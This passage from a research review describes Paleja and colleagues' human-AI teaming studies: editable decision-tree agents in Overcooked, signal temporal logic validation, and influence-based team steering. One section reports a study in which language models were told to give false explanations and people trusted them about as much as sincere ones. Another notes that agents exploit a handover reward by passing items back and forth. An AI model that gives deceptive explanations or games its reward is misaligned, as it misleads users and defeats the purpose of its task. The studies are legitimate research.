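An independent study had similar findings. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) counted how often one player's action set up the other's, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the partner to pick up. They excluded handovers that went in circles or didn't contribute to a finished soup. Teams that paired a person with a state-of-the-art agent consistently had few useful handovers, and a high score did not reliably mean that the players were cooperating. A capable person can keep the shared score high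 by compensating for an agent that ignores them.

Working separately is not a fault in itself if it earns just as much. In Optional Collaboration it earns about a quarter less.

### Trees that people can edit

To address this, Paleja and colleagues let the person change the agent. They used *Interpretable Discrete Control Trees*. Like the driving trees, these are trained in their readable form, but they choose from a list of actions instead of setting a steering angle. Each node tests one of 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what a player is holding. Each leaf gives probabilities for high-level actions such as "get an onion", and ordinary path-planning software handles the walking. A penalty during training helps concentrate each leaf's probabilities on a few actions. Leaves with a single fixed action would have been easier to read, but trees built that way didn't learn to play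 as well.

Small trees are also hard to train, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves and then shrank them. Their method, *contextual pruning*, removes branches that no situation can reach, so the smaller tree behaves exactly as the large one did. For example, if a node near the top has already tested whether the player is holding an onion, a lower node that repeats the test has only one possible outcome, and the software can delete that node and its unused branch.

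The trees shrank from 256 leaves to two in one kitchen and three in the other. A two-leaf tree makes a single yes-or-no test, so it is about as readable as a policy can be, but its size also means that training had found only a very simple way to play.

After each round, a person could open the tree in an editor, add or remove nodes, change which fact a node tests, and change the actions and their probabilities. The tree could have up to 16 leaves, and there was no time limit.

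### Fifty people, four rounds

The experiment had five groups of ten people:

- **Editable tree:** the person could edit the agent's tree between rounds.
- **Self-updating tree:** the agent spent five minutes retraining on the person's recent play, then showed its new tree. It kept the old one if the new one was worse.
- **Visible fixed tree:** the person could study the tree between rounds but not change it.
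- **Hidden fixed tree:** the agent used the same fixed tree, but the person never saw it.
- **Black-box network:** the agent was a neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

Each participant played four rounds in Optional Collaboration and four in Forced Coordination, where a barrier separates the players and they have to pass items across. The researchers slowed the game so that both players moved at the same time, which prevented the agent from scoring more just by moving faster. The table compares each participant's best score over the four rounds in each setting.

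| Group | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editable tree | Below the network (p < .001) | Above the other three tree groups (each p < .05); no significant difference from the network |
| Self-updating tree | Below the network (p < .01) | Below the network (p < .001) |
| Visible fixed tree | Below the network (p < .01) | Below the network (p < .001) |
| Hidden fixed tree | Below the network (p < .05) | Below the network (p < .001) |

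Editing the tree helped in one of the two kitchens, but the advantage there is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers had told people to aim for their highest score in the last round, and in that round the editable tree was significantly better than only one alternative, the tree people could see but not edit.

Seeing the tree without being able to change it made no significant difference to the score in either kitchen. People read the tree during the breaks, so distraction can't be the reason this time. A tree with two or three leaves may contain little that a player wouldn't notice after a round or two. People did view the agent more positively in Optional Collaboration when they could see its tree (p < .05), according to Paleja's thesis, so how much they liked the agent again didn't match how well they performed with it.

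The black-box network was a better player than the trees before it worked with people. With the simulated partners from training, it averaged 403 in Forced Coordination and 295 in Optional Collaboration, while the trees averaged 315 and 171. Paleja and colleagues attribute the network's success with people to this initial advantage, which they say black-box models have because they are easier to train. The network also trained with a whole population of partners, while each tree trained with only one. The experiment therefore can't show that being unreadable is an advantage, or how much a readable agent of equal skill would help. Comparing the four tree groups, which all started from the same policy, is a fairer test of the effects of seeing and editing a policy.

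According to the abstract, every approach fell short of a simple collaborative heuristic. This heuristic was a pair of scripted players that scored 408, and the comparison covers Optional Collaboration only. Because both players were scripted, the figure shows what good teamwork could score in that kitchen, but not what a person would have scored with a scripted partner. A sixth group testing that pairing would have been useful.

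In Optional Collaboration, scores rose significantly from the first round to the last with the editable tree and with the self-updating tree (both p < .01). People familiar with decision trees improved more (p < .01). In Forced Coordination, scores with the editable tree fell after the first round and later recovered, and a few people eventually beat the best score anyone achieved with the network. The researchers compare this to how human teams often get worse before they settle into roles, but four rounds are too few to tell whether the same thing happened here.

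Many people found the editor hard to use. Its average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of almost 28. Most participants were engineering students, so other users would probably find it even harder. One participant couldn't get the agent to cooperate and gave up, saying "so I'll do what it wants me to do".

### Recommendations and a later answer

Paleja and colleagues draw four recommendations from the study:

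1. Develop ways to train readable agents that start out as good as black-box ones.
2. Train agents to collaborate, and test them in settings where collaboration pays.
3. Build editing interfaces that people of different abilities can use, during play as well as between rounds.
4. Study teams over many more rounds.

They also suggest letting people instruct the agent in ordinary language and having the software check their edits for logical mistakes. Paleja adds that such checks matter for safety, because a person editing a policy may accidentally introduce unsafe behavior.

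The trees that a language model wrote for Zhang and colleagues are a promising answer to the first recommendation. In tests with AI partners, they scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all ten combinations of kitchen and player position. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the trees averaged 166 to Fictitious Co-Play's 136 from one starting position and 162 to its 138 from the other. A readable agent no longer has to start out as the weaker player, so an experiment like Paleja's could now compare readable and black-box teammates of similar skill.

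## Research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Purdue

At Lincoln Laboratory, Paleja helped test *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for stating what a system must do over time. Engineers use STL, like decision trees, to try to make a robot's behavior readable. A computer can check the behavior against an STL statement, and each part of the statement translates into ordinary words, so many researchers call STL interpretable. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can use it to judge if a robot will do what they want.

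### Rules in temporal logic

An STL specification combines conditions on measured quantities with time limits. For a robot on a grid, where X and Y give its square, a short one might be:

ALWAYS from time 0 to time 20 (Y > 5) AND EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30 (X = 8 AND Y = 2)

The formula G[0,20](y > 5) ∧ F[0,30](x = 8 ∧ y = 2) requires the robot to keep y above 5 for the first 20 steps and reach square (8, 2) by step 30.

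Suppose the goal is (8, 2), an opponent stands at (4, 4), and the robot loses if it comes within one square of the opponent. The first rule keeps the robot two rows away, but only until step 20. A robot at (4, 6) could then move down to (4, 5), right next to the opponent, and still reach the goal at step 28. It would lose the game even though it satisfied the whole specification.

Participants had to find gaps like this one. For each of ten specifications, they saw a map and decided whether every allowed path led to a win (valid) or at least one led to a loss (invalid). The real specifications used the same half-verbal notation but were much longer, with 43 to 97 symbols.

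The task is a simple case of *validation*, which means checking that a system does what people want. *Verification* checks only that it meets its written requirements, which a computer can often do. Validation needs human judgment because in real projects nobody has written down everything people want. The researchers used winning the game as a substitute for what people want so that they could mark the answers.

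They also tried to make people better at it through *active learning*, a teaching method in which students work with the material as well as reading it. There were three conditions:

- **Control:** people studied the specification and answered.
- **Active learning without feedback:** before answering "valid", people had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one losing path that obeyed it.
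- **Active learning with feedback:** people did the same, but the software rejected any path that broke the specification.

Accuracy was 62% in the control condition, 66% without feedback and 67% with it. The differences were not significant (p = .453). Overall accuracy averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 15%, compared with 50% for guessing. Drawing the paths roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to 36 without feedback and 40 with it.

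These figures exclude eight people who gave up, leaving only 13 to 15 per condition. By a rough calculation, groups of this size could reliably show only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, so active learning may have had a small benefit that went undetected. But even in the best condition, people got a third of the answers wrong.

The drawings suggest that people made mistakes because they found winning paths, as the task required, and took them as evidence that no losing path existed. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. One participant had a better strategy, imagining a robot that was trying to get caught. People were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

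### Why readable rules were not enough

An STL specification is readable in principle, since someone who knows a handful of operators can say what each part means and check a given path against it step by step. Even this was difficult in practice: in the condition without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification. But validation is about all the paths that the rules allow, and a person can understand each rule without knowing what the rules permit in combination, so readable parts alone don't show that a specification is interpretable.

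The same caution applies to decision trees. In Paleja's earlier studies, people worked out what a tree would do with a given input, which is much easier than finding an input that would make it behave incorrectly.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people did a similar task and averaged 45% ± 20% accuracy. According to Hurley and colleagues, accuracy stayed below 50% even when participants saw the rules translated into ordinary language or decision trees, and experts in formal methods did only slightly better than novices. Active learning can't explain the higher scores in the later study, because the control group in that study also reached 62%.

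The earlier team had also surveyed a decade of papers that called temporal logic interpretable. Only about 10% cited any support for the claim, and none tested it on people. Hurley and colleagues compare this to calling a learning method accurate without measuring its accuracy.

Part of the difficulty came from the specifications, which the researchers deliberately wrote with fixed coordinates because a rule such as "always stay more than two squares from the opponent" would have made the answer obvious. Most participants were also new to formal methods, and they had a single session to learn. The study therefore doesn't rule out that people could validate better-written specifications or improve with practice. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software find borderline cases, such as paths that only just satisfy the rules, and show them to the person.

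### Trust in a language model's explanations

Explanations in ordinary language avoid the problem of notation, but people may trust them whether or not they are true. Sharma, Siu and colleagues, including Paleja, studied this at Lincoln in *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024). They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters using AI assistants to help finalize headlines. The assistants' responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, accessed in April 2024, so the results are about models that are now well out of date.

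The survey compared 11 styles of response. In some, the model explained its headline beforehand, and in others afterward. Some explanations drew on a related topic, and some on five similar texts by the same author. In the "fake" styles, the researchers told the model to give a false explanation. In one style, the response included no reasons but began with a claim that the assistant had thought deeply and considered many possibilities.

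People first rated each response separately, on a five-point scale, for how much sense it made, how useful it was and how much they trusted the assistant. Style made no significant difference to any of these ratings (p = .86, .92 and .60). Average ratings were close to 4, even for the fake explanations.

They then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness. Sincere explanations ranked highest, followed by fake explanations, and then the response that only claimed to have thought deeply without giving reasons. Most of the differences were highly significant, with p-values below one in a million.

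The ranking result probably overstates the benefit of explaining. Several comparisons depended on that one response without reasons, and participants said its claim of deep thought made them trust it less. A headline with no comment would have been a fairer baseline. Ranking also forces people to separate responses they might otherwise consider equally good.

A five-point rating scale leaves little room for differences when most people agree with every statement, so the lack of a significant effect in the ratings doesn't prove that people trusted true and false explanations equally. But people usually see one answer at a time, and the study found no sign that they noticed the deception in that situation.

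The study also didn't establish that the other explanations were "sincere." The researchers assumed that these explanations reflected how the model had reached its answer, and they list this assumption as a key limitation. Readers can't check a language model's account of itself as they can check the path through a decision tree. The study measured only how much people said they trusted the assistant, so it can't show whether explanations helped anyone choose a better headline.

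### Practice partners, supplies at sea and new behaviors

Another Lincoln project used agents to help people work with other people. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen et al., 2024) tested whether an agent could replace a missing teammate in practice, since teams usually need everyone present to practice together. In the study's version of Overcooked-AI, a waiter recommends dishes and a chef cooks them, and each has information that the other lacks. Trainee waiters practiced for 75 minutes with a human chef, a hand-programmed agent or an agent that imitated human chefs. A fourth group had no practice. All four groups then played with human chefs they had not met.

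The imitating agent used the learning method from Personalized Neural Trees to reproduce different styles of play, but it was the weakest partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams that practiced with it scored 0.42 below teams with a human chef and 0.29 below teams with the hand-programmed agent (both p < .001).

Neither the choice of practice partner nor skipping practice significantly affected later scores with human chefs. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether an agent is as good a practice partner as a person. The study had 52 volunteers, some of whom served as chefs, so the groups of trainees were small. The researchers also suspect that random game scenarios hid any benefit, and that practice was too different from the test because only the practice games included video replays of the chef.

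People rated the human chefs above both agents on nearly every measure, although nobody had told them which partners were human. They rated the two agents about the same despite the large gap in team scores.

Two papers from 2025 extended Paleja's earlier work on robot teams and demonstrations. *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination for Replenishment at Sea* is about scheduling resupply operations in changing weather. The researchers built a simulation with two types of agents, limited resources and real wave data. Like HetNet, their algorithm, SchedHGNN, uses a neural network designed for teams with different kinds of members. It also gives agents an extra reward to improve coordination.

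*Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja et al., 2025) addresses how a robot can go beyond the examples it has seen. For instance, a robot that has watched people put an object down in several places should be able to put it somewhere new. Encouraging variety alone can produce behavior that is new but useless. The paper's method, Guided Strategy Discovery, also learns a measure of which behaviors are relevant to the task and uses it to guide the search toward new behaviors that still accomplish the task. Unlike Personalized Neural Trees, this method tries to generate styles that nobody demonstrated.

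### Steering a team toward better play

At Purdue, Paleja returned to agents that must work with unfamiliar partners, a problem called zero-shot coordination. Methods for this usually train the agent with varied partners, as Fictitious Co-Play does. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that variety is not enough, because no simulated population covers everything people do, and an agent that learns to cope with everyone may settle into a safe routine that falls short of good teamwork. The problem is harder when the agent joins two people, because it must also fit in with whatever they are already doing.

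Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering, first trains five simulated teams to play well in different ways. The agents receive the game's reward, a small bonus for choosing actions unusual among the teams, and an *influence reward* for setting up their teammates.

To calculate the influence reward, the software identifies the action that would change the kitchen most at that moment, judging by where the players and objects are and who is holding what. One predictor estimates the chance, b, that a teammate will take this action within the next four steps, given only the current situation. A second predictor makes the same estimate, q, but also knows what the first agent has just done. The agent's reward is the average over its teammates of

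max(q − b, 0)

For example, one agent might put an onion on a shared counter and raise a teammate's chance of making the key move from 0.30 to 0.55. With one teammate, the reward is 0.25. If there is also a third player, whose chance falls from 0.20 to 0.15, that fall counts as zero and the average is 0.125. (Real values are typically around 0.001, so the software multiplies them by five.)

Rewarding handovers directly would be simpler, but agents can exploit that by passing an item back and forth. Sheng and Paleja tested a handover bonus in Pipeline, a three-player kitchen where players have to move ingredients along a chain. Agents with the bonus averaged 48, compared with 105 for agents with no bonus and 156 for agents with the influence reward.

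Influence is not always useful, however, so the second stage links styles of play to results. A neural network looks at the last 20 steps of a game and estimates how closely they resemble each of the five teams, as probabilities that add up to one. Each team, m, also has a quality score, S(m), between 0 and 1, based on how well it performed. The expected quality of the current play is then

Q = Σ p(m) S(m)

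where p(m) is the probability that the play matches team m.

In the third stage, a new agent trains with partners from the five teams and receives a *steering reward* whenever Q rises over the next ten steps:

steering reward = max(Q later − Q now, 0)

With two teams, of quality 0.2 and 0.9, the current play might match them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, giving an expected quality of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If the probabilities later shift to 0.4 and 0.6, expected quality rises to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62, and the steering reward is the increase, 0.21. The software adds half of this to the game's own reward.

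A fall in Q is not penalized, so an agent could in principle let play get worse and collect the bonus again as play recovered, though the small bonus limits the incentive. Sheng and Paleja chose this form to keep training stable.

The researchers train one such agent for each position in the kitchen, then train a single policy to imitate all of them. This policy still receives the network's summary of recent play, so it can adjust to its team.

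### Thirty people in three kitchens

Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people. Ten each played with one machine partner, and the other 20 played in pairs, with one machine partner per pair. Everyone played in three kitchens with the new agent and with two strong alternatives, MEP and GAMMA. MEP trains with a population of partners that are trained to differ from one another, and GAMMA uses a generative model to simulate varied partners. Participants were not allowed to talk.

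| Kitchen | One person and a machine | Two people and a machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced Coordination | No significant gain | 479.1, against 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA (both p = .035) |
| Pipeline | 251.4, against 217.0 for MEP (p = .039) and 173.7 for GAMMA (p = .0039) | No significant gain |
| Asymmetric Advantages | No significant gain | No significant gain |

The new agent was significantly better in only two of the six cases. The strongest result is against GAMMA in two-player Pipeline, where the p-value is the lowest the test can give with ten people after correction, which means all ten scored higher with the new agent. The other three significant results are weaker because the researchers corrected for the two comparisons within each case but not for testing six cases.

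The pattern partly fits their explanation that steering helps most when players must complete a long chain of actions before earning any reward. Pipeline has the longest chain, and Asymmetric Advantages offers easier early rewards. But three-player Pipeline showed no clear gain with people, although by that reasoning it should have.

Learned agents still play three-player Pipeline badly, and a simple hand-designed passing routine beats them all. Two standard training methods scored 68% and 63% below the routine, which implies that it scored about 330, roughly twice the score of agents trained with the influence reward. In Paleja's 2024 study with editable agents, a scripted pair had also outscored the learned ones.

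In the three-player games, people trusted their machine teammates less than their human ones. People generally rated the new agent more favorably than the other two machines, so the gap in trust wasn't specific to this method.

Purdue University lists explainable AI among Paleja's research interests, but he and Sheng do not claim that this agent is interpretable. Its policy is a neural network, and participants received no information about how it worked. The match with the five known teams might be useful to show a human partner, but the study used it only to train and guide the agent.

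Sheng and Paleja warn that a "poorly aligned AI teammate" could disrupt coordination between people, pursue the task reward even when it conflicts with what users want, or encourage efficient habits that not everyone on the team would choose. They state that their method "does not guarantee alignment with human values or individual preferences". They recommend evaluating such agents before deployment with data on human preferences, safety constraints and oversight suited to the field of use, so that better coordination doesn't undermine fairness or users' autonomy and trust.
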